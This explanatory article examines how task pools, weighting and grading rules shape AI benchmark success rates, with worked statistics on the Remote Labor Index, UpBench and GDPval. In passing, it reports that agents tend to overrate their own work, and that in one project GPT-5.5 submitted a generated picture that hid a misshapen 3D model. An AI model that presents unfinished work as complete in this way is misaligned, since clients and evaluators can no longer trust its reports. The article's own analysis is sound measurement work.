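# How the choice of tasks shapes AI benchmark success and failure rates

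## What a benchmark percentage is a percentage of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Researchers run a model on the tasks and usually publish the share it passes as a single percentage. Many older benchmarks consist of exam-style questions. In 2025 several groups built new ones from paid work, and readers can easily mistake a percentage from such a test for the share of human work that AI can do.

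Two of these tests gave very different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that it completed 1.7% of freelance projects, while *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported 19.6% of freelance jobs. Both figures are correct, but they are percentages of very different collections of work. Half the Remote Labor Index projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, whereas the UpBench researchers picked jobs that were simple and well defined. The two groups also marked the work by different rules, so the tasks may not account for the whole gap.

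### The parts of the fraction

Survey statisticians have long had terms for this problem, and a simple example can introduce them. Suppose a town council wants to know what share of household plumbing repairs a first-year apprentice can finish alone. The council can't watch every repair in town, so it borrows one local firm's job book, removes the emergencies and anything that needs two people, and gives the apprentice the remaining 100 jobs. The apprentice finishes 41 of them.

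The numerator is 41, and the denominator, the set of cases over which the rate is calculated, is 100. Those 100 jobs are the task pool, which is what remains after sourcing and filtering. The job book is the sampling frame, the list from which jobs could have been drawn. All the household plumbing repairs in town form the target population, which Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines as "the set of units about which information is wanted". The task mix is each kind of job's share of the pool, here 80% simple repairs such as dripping taps and 20% complex ones such as boiler faults. The headline figure, the number people will remember, is 41%.

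Lohr's *Coverage and Sampling* defines coverage as the percentage of the population of interest that the sampling frame includes. Benchmark builders usually discard many tasks after drawing them from the frame, so it makes sense to measure a benchmark's coverage after filtering, as the share of the target population that the final task pool could represent. Say the kinds of job in the firm's book make up 70% of the town's repairs, and filtering removes emergencies and two-person jobs, which account for 25 of those 70 points. Coverage is then 45%. We can't infer anything from the apprentice's score about the other 55% of repairs without a reason to think they resemble the ones in the pool.

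### How the task mix sets the rate

A headline figure is a weighted average. Let the pool contain $N$ tasks, of which $n_k$ belong to type $k$, and let the model pass $s_k$ of those. The overall rate is the total of the passes divided by $N$, and splitting it by type gives

$$R = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{N} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{s_k}{n_k} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of type $k$ in the pool and $p_k$ is the success rate on that type. The weights add up to 1. The person who assembles the pool sets the $w_k$, and the model's ability shows only in the $p_k$.

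The apprentice succeeds on 50% of simple repairs and 5% of complex ones. In a pool that is 80% simple, the rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. If the council had borrowed the book of a firm that specialises in boilers, with only 20% simple jobs, the same apprentice would have scored 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of simple jobs raises the score by 4.5 points, so the builder of the pool can set the score anywhere between 5% and 50% without any change in the apprentice's skill.

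This also makes comparisons between pools misleading. A weaker apprentice who manages 40% of simple repairs and, like the better one, 5% of complex repairs would score 33% on the first pool, more than double the better apprentice's score on the second.

Differences this large between task types occur in practice. When Yi and colleagues broke down GPT-5's first attempts by category, the rate ranged from 53% on web, mobile and software development to 6% on administrative support. A reader who has the rates for each type can weight them to match, for example, the mix of work in their own office, and calculate an overall rate for that mix. They can't do this with the headline figure alone.

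Reweighting cannot, however, account for a type of work that never entered the pool, because nobody has measured the success rate on it. The success rate $p_k$ also depends on which tasks of type $k$ the builder kept, so it is not a fixed property of the model. If the council kept only the boiler faults that last year's apprentices had failed to fix, the share of complex jobs could stay at 20% while the success rate on them dropped from 5% towards zero.

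### Counting by task, price or hours

The formula above gives every task one vote, which is a choice and not the only sensible one. More generally, let $s_i$ be 1 if the model passes task $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $v_i$ be the value that task $i$ carries:

$$R_v = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,s_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Setting every $v_i$ to 1 gives the usual rate. Setting $v_i$ to the price of the task gives the share of the money, and setting it to the hours a professional needed gives the share of the working time. Suppose the apprentice gets nine small repairs at $50 and two hours each, and one bathroom refit at $4,050 and 42 hours. If the apprentice completes the repairs but fails the refit, that is 90% of the jobs, 30% of the hours and 10% of the money.

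The *Remote Labor Index* shows the same effect with real projects, because Mazeika and colleagues published results both by project and by price. GPT-5's 1.7% is four projects out of 240. It earned $1,180 out of a possible $143,991, which is about 0.8%, or half its rate by project. Grok 4, a model from xAI, passed one more project than GPT-5 but earned only $858, so the ranking of the two models depends on whether one counts projects or dollars. Prices are very uneven, with a median of $200 and a mean of $632.60, so a price-weighted rate depends heavily on a few expensive projects. Hours are uneven too (a median of 11.5 and a mean of 28.9), but the published metrics do not include a rate by hours.

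The right weighting depends on the question. Counting projects equally suits someone asking how often they could hand a job to a model, and weighting by price suits someone asking how much freelance income is exposed. Weighting by price makes the rate more sensitive to individual projects. The most expensive projects in the index cost over $10,000, so passing one would raise the dollar rate by about seven percentage points but the project rate by only 0.4.

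### Success and failure

The best agent in the first round of the *Remote Labor Index* succeeded on 2.5% of projects and failed on the other 97.5%. When these rates change, the relative change is larger in the smaller one. If success doubles from 2.5% to 5%, failure falls from 97.5% to 95%, a relative drop of under 3%, and a reader who follows the failure rate will conclude that hardly anything happened. Near the top of the scale, a rise in success from 95% to 97.5% looks minor, but it halves the failure rate.

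A success rate near zero can hide improvement, because a model's score doesn't rise when its work gets much closer to acceptable without reaching it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of AI submissions and converted the preferences into a rating. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, although nearly all projects still failed.

### Sampling error and selection error

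Sampling error and selection error can each make a benchmark percentage differ from the true rate in the target population. Sampling error comes from which jobs happen to be drawn. Another 100 jobs from the same book would have given the apprentice a slightly different score. Selection error comes from how the pool was put together, for example from a book that overstates the share of simple jobs. Drawing more jobs from the same book reduces sampling error but not selection error.

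The standard treatment of sampling error in AI evaluation starts from an assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If the draws are independent and the model passes a share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance deviation, is

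$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The standard error on the apprentice's 41% is 4.9 points with 100 jobs and 0.49 points with 10,000, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many tasks. Related tasks reduce the error less than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 when he treated every question as independent.

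A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If the draw were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The textbook version, $\hat p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, where several of the best-known figures on AI and paid work lie. A model that fails all of 20 tasks gets an interval of zero width, as though its failure on every future task were certain. With 240 tasks, one to three passes give a lower limit below 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and found that with 100 questions the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

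For a single pass rate they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927. Wilson kept the unknown true rate $p$ inside the standard error, instead of replacing it with the observed rate, and solved $(\hat p - p)^2 = z^2 p(1-p)/n$ for $p$. The two solutions of this quadratic equation are the limits of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

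with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. The lower limit can never be negative, an advantage that NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, singles out. Failing all of 20 tasks now gives a range from 0% to 16%, which is a much fairer account of what 20 tasks can establish.

The formula gives GPT-5 a range of 0.65% to 4.2% for its four projects out of 240, and 15.6% to 24.2% for its 19.6% of 322 jobs. These ranges don't overlap, so chance in which tasks were selected does not explain the gap. Within the *Remote Labor Index*, however, the best agent's 2.5% has a range of 1.2% to 5.3%, which overlaps most of GPT-5's range there, and the order of the agents depends on one or two projects. Published results often omit such ranges. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) describes reporting a single accuracy number per model as still the dominant practice, and found in a reanalysis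 of nine models ranked on the MMLU knowledge test that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The second kind of accuracy needs a wider interval, but even that interval does not cover questions unlike those in the benchmark. If the benchmark contains mostly simple tasks, the larger population is also assumed to contain mostly simple tasks.

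If type $k$ makes up a share $W_k$ of the target population and $w_k$ of the pool, selection error shifts the score by $\sum_k (w_k - W_k)\,p_k$, regardless of the number of tasks. Suppose only 20% of the town's repairs are simple, so that the apprentice's true rate is 14%, but the council tests on the pool that is 80% simple. The score is then 41%, which is 27 points too high. The Wilson interval runs from 32% to 51% with 100 jobs and from 40% to 42% with 10,000. Neither interval contains 14%, because testing more jobs from the same pool only narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

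Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a 2021 online survey in India, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated how many adults had had a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. Its error averaged 37% against official records, while a designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14%. The usual protection is probability sampling, in which every possible sample has a known chance of selection. Yi and colleagues say they sampled for feasibility, not to represent the marketplace.

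A skewed pool can distort model rankings and measures of progress, even though every model faces the same skew. The vaccine surveys give only partial support for relying on such comparisons. The study of the Indian data holds that unrepresentative surveys can still reveal relative patterns if researchers use them appropriately, but *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that two large American surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination rose. With weighted averages, the gap between models A and B on a shared pool is $\sum_k w_k\,(p_k^A - p_k^B)$, which still depends on the weights. If a new model improves from 50% to 70% on simple tasks and not at all on complex ones, its score rises by 16 points on a pool that is 80% simple but by only four on a pool that is 20% simple.

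## The Remote Labor Index: 240 projects standing for remote work

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects, each with a brief, input files and the finished work of a human professional. In one project, the client asks for new designs for an apartment, based on a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements. The work includes three versions of the bathroom and six furniture layouts, with lighting and electrical plans for the final choice. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on it, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI.

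An AI agent (a model with software that lets it work with files and programs) gets the same brief and files as the professional. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues describe how they chose the projects in enough detail for readers to trace the effect of each choice on that rate.

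### From 64 categories to 23

The researchers began with Upwork, a freelance marketplace that sorts its jobs into 64 categories. They also considered O*NET, a database of US occupations, but found it suited long-term jobs better than self-contained freelance projects.

The Remote Labor Index then excluded categories that were hard to turn into a standardised test. A single freelancer had to be able to do the work remotely without talking to the client, which ruled out local photography, project management and tutoring. Graders had to be able to judge the result immediately, which ruled out search engine optimisation because its effects take time to appear. They also had to be able to view the result on a web platform, so desktop applications were excluded. Further rules removed open-ended contracts, the testing of clients' live websites and most legal work, where the files might contain personal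 information.

Mazeika and colleagues report 43 eligible categories in their main text but 45 in the appendix. They also name 18 excluded categories in the appendix, which would leave 46. These differences hardly affect the scores, but they make it impossible to reconstruct the exact sampling frame from the paper.

To collect projects, the researchers posted one job on Upwork for each eligible category, however busy the category was, and asked the freelancers they hired for samples of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and paid them an average of $41 per sample. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. They could sell only work they had the rights to, so the samples may lean towards portfolio pieces and away from confidential work.

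Several rounds of review reduced the collection to 240 projects. By the researchers' count, 207 of these came through the category posts. The researchers also looked for unusual kinds of work, which added seven projects from freelancers and 33 found online and used with permission. These numbers add up to 247, so two of the groups probably overlap. Because the online projects weren't among the 550 samples, a little under 40% of the samples survived, rather than 44% (240 out of 550).

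The reviewers kept a project only if the brief and files contained everything needed to complete it. A freelancer who finds a gap in a brief can write to the client, but the researchers instructed the agents not to ask questions. The projects are therefore tidier than many real commissions. Brand and Burnham consider this tidiness less unrealistic for freelance work than it would be for an office job, where an employee must handle many files and systems at once.

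According to the paper, the surviving projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, or 36%. The share of jobs covered could be higher or lower, because some categories hold far more jobs than others. Around 20 eligible categories ended up with no projects. The published list of final categories, which has only 22 names, contains nothing from accounting and bookkeeping, virtual assistance or machine learning, although the researchers had not ruled these out. A category can also be on the list without its usual work being in the index. For example, the list includes Language Tutoring & Interpretation, even though the rules don't allow tutoring.

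Six of the seven largest categories are video and animation, 3D modelling and computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio production and architecture. Music composition, which Upwork files under audio, makes up about 6% of the index. Brand and Burnham trace this emphasis on multimedia to the rule that graders must be able to see or hear the output. The rule also made back-end development, the programming behind a website that visitors never see, less likely to be included. Models in 2025 were much better at code and text than at video or 3D design, so the rule probably lowered their scores.

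### Dropping the writing jobs

Mazeika and colleagues left out one group of categories for a different reason. AI could already do many content-writing projects, so these "would not provide much information to include". They dropped Content Writing and related categories, and their exclusion list also includes business writing and marketing copywriting. Editing and proofreading was the only one of Upwork's four writing categories that remained eligible.

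This is selection on failure, which means keeping tasks because models fail them or dropping tasks because models solve them. The researchers applied it only to whole categories, and they say they did not remove individual projects from the other categories for being within reach of current models. Some writing also stayed in the pool under other categories, and report writing was among the tasks agents did well.

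Their reason makes sense for a test that compares models. If every model passes a task, the task can't help to rank them. But many readers take the automation rate as a measure of how much remote work AI can do, and for that purpose the solved tasks matter as much as the unsolved ones. Suppose the missing writing jobs would have made up a share $w$ of a larger pool, and an agent would have passed a share $p$ of them. Its rate on the larger pool would be

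$$R' = (1-w)\,R + w\,p$$

where $R$ is the published rate. If writing made up 10% of the pool and the best agent of 2025 passed 40% of it, the rate would rise from 2.5% to 6.25%. The 10% and the 40% are invented, but they show how much a single exclusion can matter when the published rate is close to zero.

Other exclusions probably raised the score. An agent that can't talk to a client would fail most tutoring jobs, and it can't photograph a house. If the researchers had included such jobs and counted them as failures, the success rate would have been even lower. Without success rates for the excluded work, we can't tell whether the exclusions raised or lowered the score overall. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than humans at the kinds of work they left out.

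### How closely the pool matches Upwork

Mazeika and colleagues concede that filtering "slightly shifted" the mix of projects but call the result a "highly representative and challenging sample of remote knowledge work". They support this with comparisons of completion time and type of work.

To compare completion times, the researchers randomly sampled 60 Upwork freelancers and looked at 275 jobs those freelancers had completed. The average time per job matched the average for the index. This is useful evidence that the projects are not unusually long or short, and it supports the claim that the index is closer to real freelance work in this respect than earlier tests with much shorter tasks. However, the 275 jobs come from only 60 people, so they are not independent of each other. The times in the index are the professionals' own reports and exist for only 84% of the projects. Two collections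 of jobs can also have the same average length while containing quite different work, such as video editing and bookkeeping.

The comparison of work types has a more serious problem. The researchers had a language model sort the project briefs into software, research and writing, and everything else, but for Upwork they had it sort the taxonomy's category names. Web Development and Chemical Engineering therefore each counted once, regardless of how many jobs clients post in them. The researchers note in the appendix that the distribution of actual jobs is "more skewed toward software tasks".

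The paper found that the index resembles Upwork's list of categories, partly because recruiters used one post for each eligible category. This doesn't show that the index resembles the work people do on Upwork. If software makes up more of that work than of the index, and agents are better at software than at animation, then the automation rate understates how many Upwork jobs in the eligible categories agents could do. Reweighting could correct for this, given job counts and success rates for each category.

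The paper gives stronger support to Mazeika and colleagues' more modest claim that the index represents freelance work better than previous benchmarks do. The index's sponsors have made broader claims. In its launch announcement, Scale AI described freelance projects as "a true distribution of complete, self-contained, economically valuable tasks". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a July 2026 issue of its newsletter, described them as "designed to be representative of real remote work across the economy". Brand and Burnham consider the index useful but conclude that there is far more remote labour than it represents. The excluded categories support their conclusion, since they include customer service and project management, which are also remote work.

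### How graders decide

Three graders independently compare each AI submission with the professional's work and give it one of three marks. The lowest mark means that a reasonable client would not accept the submission or that it satisfies the brief less well than the professional's version. The middle mark means that a client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief equally well. The highest mark means that it is also better overall. The middle and highest marks count as successes, and the majority decides.

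Under this demanding standard, a rough draft that saves a designer two days of work still fails if the client couldn't use it as delivered. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional quality, particularly in design. However, graders accept small flaws or a missing minor component in the AI's version if the professional's version has similar ones.

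Graders had up to 20 minutes per submission and took 11.4 on average. The researchers told them to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Many failures in 2025 were obvious, which helps explain how graders could so quickly assess work that took a professional several days. The AI submissions were incomplete in 35.7% of cases and contained corrupted files in 17.6%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

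The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each passed a random 3% of the submissions would also agree 94% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are better evidence of accurate grading. They reviewed every submission that the graders had passed, which guards against undeserved successes. Two of them also regraded AI work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the graders had wrongly failed.

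Finding no grading errors in 50 projects doesn't prove that there were none in the rest. Mazeika and colleagues calculate, with 95% confidence, that the graders wrongly failed at most 5.8% of projects. If the true error were that large, the best agent's success rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. Nothing suggests that it was, but when successes are this rare, even a small grading error can considerably change the reported success rate.

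### The first scores

The best agent in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial product that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. It successfully completed six of the 240 projects, a score of 2.5%. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. That total leaves out the roughly 5% of projects for which the researchers had no price. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, came last with two successful projects.

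The successes were mostly in audio and image work, such as sound effects for a retro video game or advertisements for a Halloween sale. Agents also did well at retrieving data and programming interactive charts. They would have scored higher on a pool with more of these jobs. Mazeika and colleagues describe simple web visualisations as "well within the capabilities of current AI agents" but say they are a small part of remote labour. UNU's article *Beyond the Hype* reduces the results to the statement that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks".

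The published percentages are fractions of 240, so they seem to include the ten projects that the researchers released as examples. The researchers describe the other 230 as the private set for quantitative evaluation, but a score of 2.08% is five out of 240, and no whole number of passes out of 230 gives that figure. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, mentions the risk that future models might train on the ten public projects. A model that passed all ten for that reason would gain at most 4.2 percentage points.

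### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By February 2026 the best score was 4.17%. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores for three newer models: 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5's score is equivalent to about 38 projects, compared with the six that Manus had completed. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for Fable 5's score, but the Wilson formula gives one of about 12% to 21%. The score is still the highest on the leaderboard.

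The 16.1% score in the first reports on Fable 5 came from an incomplete evaluation. Anthropic released the model on June 9 and suspended access to it after a US government order on June 12. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the evaluation covered only 218 of the 240 projects before access ended. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that the Center for AI Safety described the missing projects as evenly spread across fields and levels of difficulty.

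Access returned on July 1, and the revised score of 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes across all 240 projects, which would mean that Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22. Leaving out those 22 projects had raised the published score slightly, even though nobody had chosen them for their difficulty.

The index kept the same 240 projects, so an easier task mix can't explain the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. But the conditions the agents worked under did change.

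| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software running the model | OpenHands or Scale AI's own setup; Manus and ChatGPT agent ran as finished products | Claude Code or Codex CLI, the model makers' own coding agents, with an added tool for operating graphical programs |
| Time limit per project | One hour in the researchers' own setups | 24 hours |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
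| Professional applications | Few installed in advance | More than 30 |
| Checking the work | No separate critic | A critic agent reviews the work and sends it back for revision |

A scaffold is the software, tools and instructions that let a model act as an agent, and the choice of scaffold can clearly affect the score. In 2025 the researchers tested GPT-5 with two scaffolds. It completed four projects using typed commands but only two using a desktop with mouse and keyboard. Brand and Burnham suspect that the early scaffolds held models back. One early scaffold encouraged models to make videos with Veo 3, a separate video generator that renders text badly, so the score partly reflected Veo's weaknesses.

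According to the Center for AI Safety, agents also tend to be too optimistic about their own work. To counter this, the critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the results with the brief, as a demanding client might. The worker agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out.

Better test conditions probably don't account for the whole increase. Brand and Burnham report that the team had already extended the time limit and installed more software before it tested Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which scored only 3.75%. In the July round, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because the model costs more per unit of text, so the extra money didn't buy three times as much work.

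Separating the effects of models and scaffolds would require running a 2025 model under the 2026 conditions. The leaderboard instead lists the 2025 models with their original scores, so the rise is best read as progress in models and scaffolds together. Their combined performance matters to an employer who wants to know what AI can do now, but it is a poor measure of how fast the models alone are improving.

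Fable 5's spending limit of $150 is three-quarters of the median project price of $200, and the automation rate counts a success even if the agent costs more than the freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues also use a measure they call autoflation, which excludes such successes. It is the percentage by which the total price of the projects would fall if a buyer used AI wherever it succeeded for less money than the freelancer.

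The missing writing jobs also affect the growth rate. On the published pool, the best score grew by a factor of 6.3. If the hypothetical 10% of writing jobs were included, and Manus passed 40% of them and Fable 5 passed 60%, the scores would be 6.25% and 20.2%, a factor of 3.2. Removing work that models could already do lowers the starting score, so later progress looks faster in relative terms.

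### An automated judge that was too generous

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge was an agent that opened both versions of a project in the appropriate applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%, then kept that threshold for two newer models.

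The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human graders passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge overstated success by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8. If the center had published the judge's pass rates as scores, Opus 4.8 would have appeared to do better than Fable 5 did under human grading.

The apartment project shows how such mistakes can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was badly misshapen and had no surface textures. A grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice this. Current agents are weak at operating the professional software this requires, so an AI judge can easily miss the flaw.

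The judge's threshold also rested on only about 32 successes out of 960 attempts, a rate of 3.3% across four models and 240 projects. Most of the work the judge had to reject in that round came from weaker models. Newer models produce work that looks better even when it is unacceptable, so the same threshold may not separate good from bad work for them.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as the human graders, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The center therefore considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work AI can complete.

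Mazeika and colleagues expected human graders to agree less often once AI submissions became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. The 94.4% agreement comes from the 2025 round, when many failures were easy to spot.

### Longer projects were not harder for AI

Longer projects should have higher failure rates because they have more parts that can go wrong. An agent that gets each part of a ten-part project right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole project only 35% of the time. Time-horizon analysis relies on a similar expectation. It describes a model's ability by the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete reliably.

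The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the index. When it grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. It concluded that time-horizon analysis works in particular fields, such as coding, but does not suit work this varied. AI still cannot do some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, while current models take only minutes to do some digital art and programming tasks that take a person hours.

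The finding depends on few successes. GPT-5.5 passed 15 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20, so each group of projects of similar length can contain only a handful of passes, and a moderate decline in success with length could easily go unnoticed. Success could also fall with length within every category but look flat across the index if the longest projects include more of the work that AI is good at.

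Even so, the result weakens one argument for calling the index representative. Mazeika and colleagues showed that their projects take people about as long as jobs on Upwork do. But if human working time barely predicts whether an AI will succeed, a set of projects can match the marketplace's working times exactly and still be much harder or easier for AI than the marketplace as a whole.

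## GDPval: tasks written to represent 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, a month before the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 1,320 office tasks, such as writing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a price quotation for medical equipment. OpenAI's researchers used official statistics to choose 44 occupations, then hired experienced professionals to write tasks for each one, whereas the Remote Labor Index took finished projects from a marketplace. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work at least as good as an expert's. GPT-5 initially scored 38.8%, compared with 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

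### From GDP to 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues chose the occupations in *GDPval* by starting with the sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine sectors qualified, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%), and together they produced about three-quarters of GDP. Construction and agriculture were below the threshold. Within each sector, the researchers ranked occupations by total wages and kept the top five that were mostly digital. Retail trade has only four, so the total is 44 rather than 45.

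Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so customer service representatives rank high despite modest salaries. The cutoff also varied widely between sectors. The fifth-ranked occupation in professional services had total annual wages of $108.8 billion, while concierges ranked fifth in real estate with $1.8 billion.

The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. General and operations managers are therefore counted under retail trade, although they work in every sector. The published retail score averages results for these managers with those for shop supervisors, pharmacists and private detectives, so it is a weak measure of how well models do shop work.

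Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, equal to roughly a tenth of US GDP. The "three-quarters of GDP" figure refers to the sectors from which the researchers picked the occupations, and the benchmark doesn't cover most of the work in those sectors.

### Using O*NET to decide which work is digital

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, lists the tasks in each occupation, with survey ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is. The Remote Labor Index team decided against using it as a source of projects. Patwardhan and colleagues used it to decide which occupations were digital enough to include in GDPval.

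They had GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, label every task 1 for "primarily digital/knowledge work" or 0 for "primarily manual/physical". Call this label $d_j$ for task $j$, and let $a_j$ be the average of the task's three ratings, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum. The occupation's digital score is

$$D = \frac{\sum_j a_j\,d_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

and an occupation needed at least 60% to qualify.

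Counter and rental clerks narrowly passed, with a score of 63.9%. GPT-4o labelled ten of their 16 O*NET tasks as digital, including answering telephones and advising customers on the care of merchandise. It labelled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical. If it had also labelled the advice about merchandise as physical, the score would have been 57.3% and the occupation would have been excluded.

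Judging by these labels, "digital" here means little more than "not physical". Registered nurses score 81% and police supervisors 76%. The weights also don't measure working time, so the nurses' 81% is not the share of a shift they spend at a screen. The frequency rating runs from 1 for tasks done yearly or less to 7 for tasks done hourly or more, which gives an hourly task only seven times the frequency score of a yearly one.

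Patwardhan and colleagues checked their digital scores against a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and found that occupations with higher scores involved more analytical and less manual work. This supports using the scores to separate mental from physical work, but it can't show that the mental work is done on a computer.

### What each step removed

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They based the tasks on their own work and supplied a request, any reference files and a finished deliverable for each. Tasks received five human reviews on average. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in all, and the 2025 scores come from those.

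| Step | Work it removes |
|---|---|
| Sectors above 5% of GDP | Occupations concentrated in smaller sectors, such as construction |
| Top five occupations by total wages | The other digital occupations in the nine sectors |
| Digital score of at least 60% | Mostly physical occupations |
| Tasks done mainly on a computer | The physical side of the chosen occupations, such as a nurse's bedside care |
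| Self-contained tasks | Work that needs colleagues, several rounds of feedback, private data, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge |
| Complexity check | Tasks that take only a few minutes |

Requiring tasks to be self-contained probably raised the scores. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the level of detail mattered by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context.

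The complexity check may instead have lowered scores. An AI reviewer flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work, though the experts could overrule it, and the shortest task in the full set takes 15 minutes. Models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, whereas success in the Remote Labor Index did not fall with length. If GDPval's pattern extends to very short tasks, models would have scored higher on a pool that included quick emails and simple lookups.

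Official statistics gave the researchers a list of occupations to choose from, but there is no equivalent list of all the work that, say, lawyers do in a year, so the professionals had to decide what was typical. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might write tasks about activities and equipment, while someone at a city community centre spends more time on scheduling and paperwork. Experts gave the public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but they rated each task separately, and a set of 30 realistic tasks can still misrepresent the overall mix of work in an occupation.

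Coverage also depends heavily on the unit counted. The 220 public tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63%), which fits the paper's description of GDPval as covering the majority of them. They involve only 208 of 1,470 specific O*NET tasks (14%), though the full set presumably covers more. Across the whole economy, coverage is even lower. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that builds such tests, finds that 29 benchmarks together cover 924 of 18,797 O*NET tasks, about 5%.

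### What counts as a win or a tie

Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and the human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In the first round, the researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three graders judge each result, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The graders could sometimes guess the source, since outputs from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok".

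Two graders agreed 71% of the time, where one calling a win and the other a tie counts as half an agreement. Agreement was much higher on the Remote Labor Index, at 94.4%, but almost everything failed there, which made agreement easy.

Because ties count as successes, a rate of 50% does not mean that a model is as good as the experts. Suppose the model wins a share $a$ of comparisons, ties $t$ and loses $b$. The two sides are level when $a = b$, and the win-or-tie rate is then

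$$a + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

GPT-5.2's 71% consisted of 50% wins and 21% ties, according to Brand and Burnham. With that share of ties, a model that won as often as it lost would score 60.5%, so GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the experts on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, the leader in September 2025 with 47.6%, was behind the experts regardless of its share of ties, because it lost the other 52.4% of comparisons.

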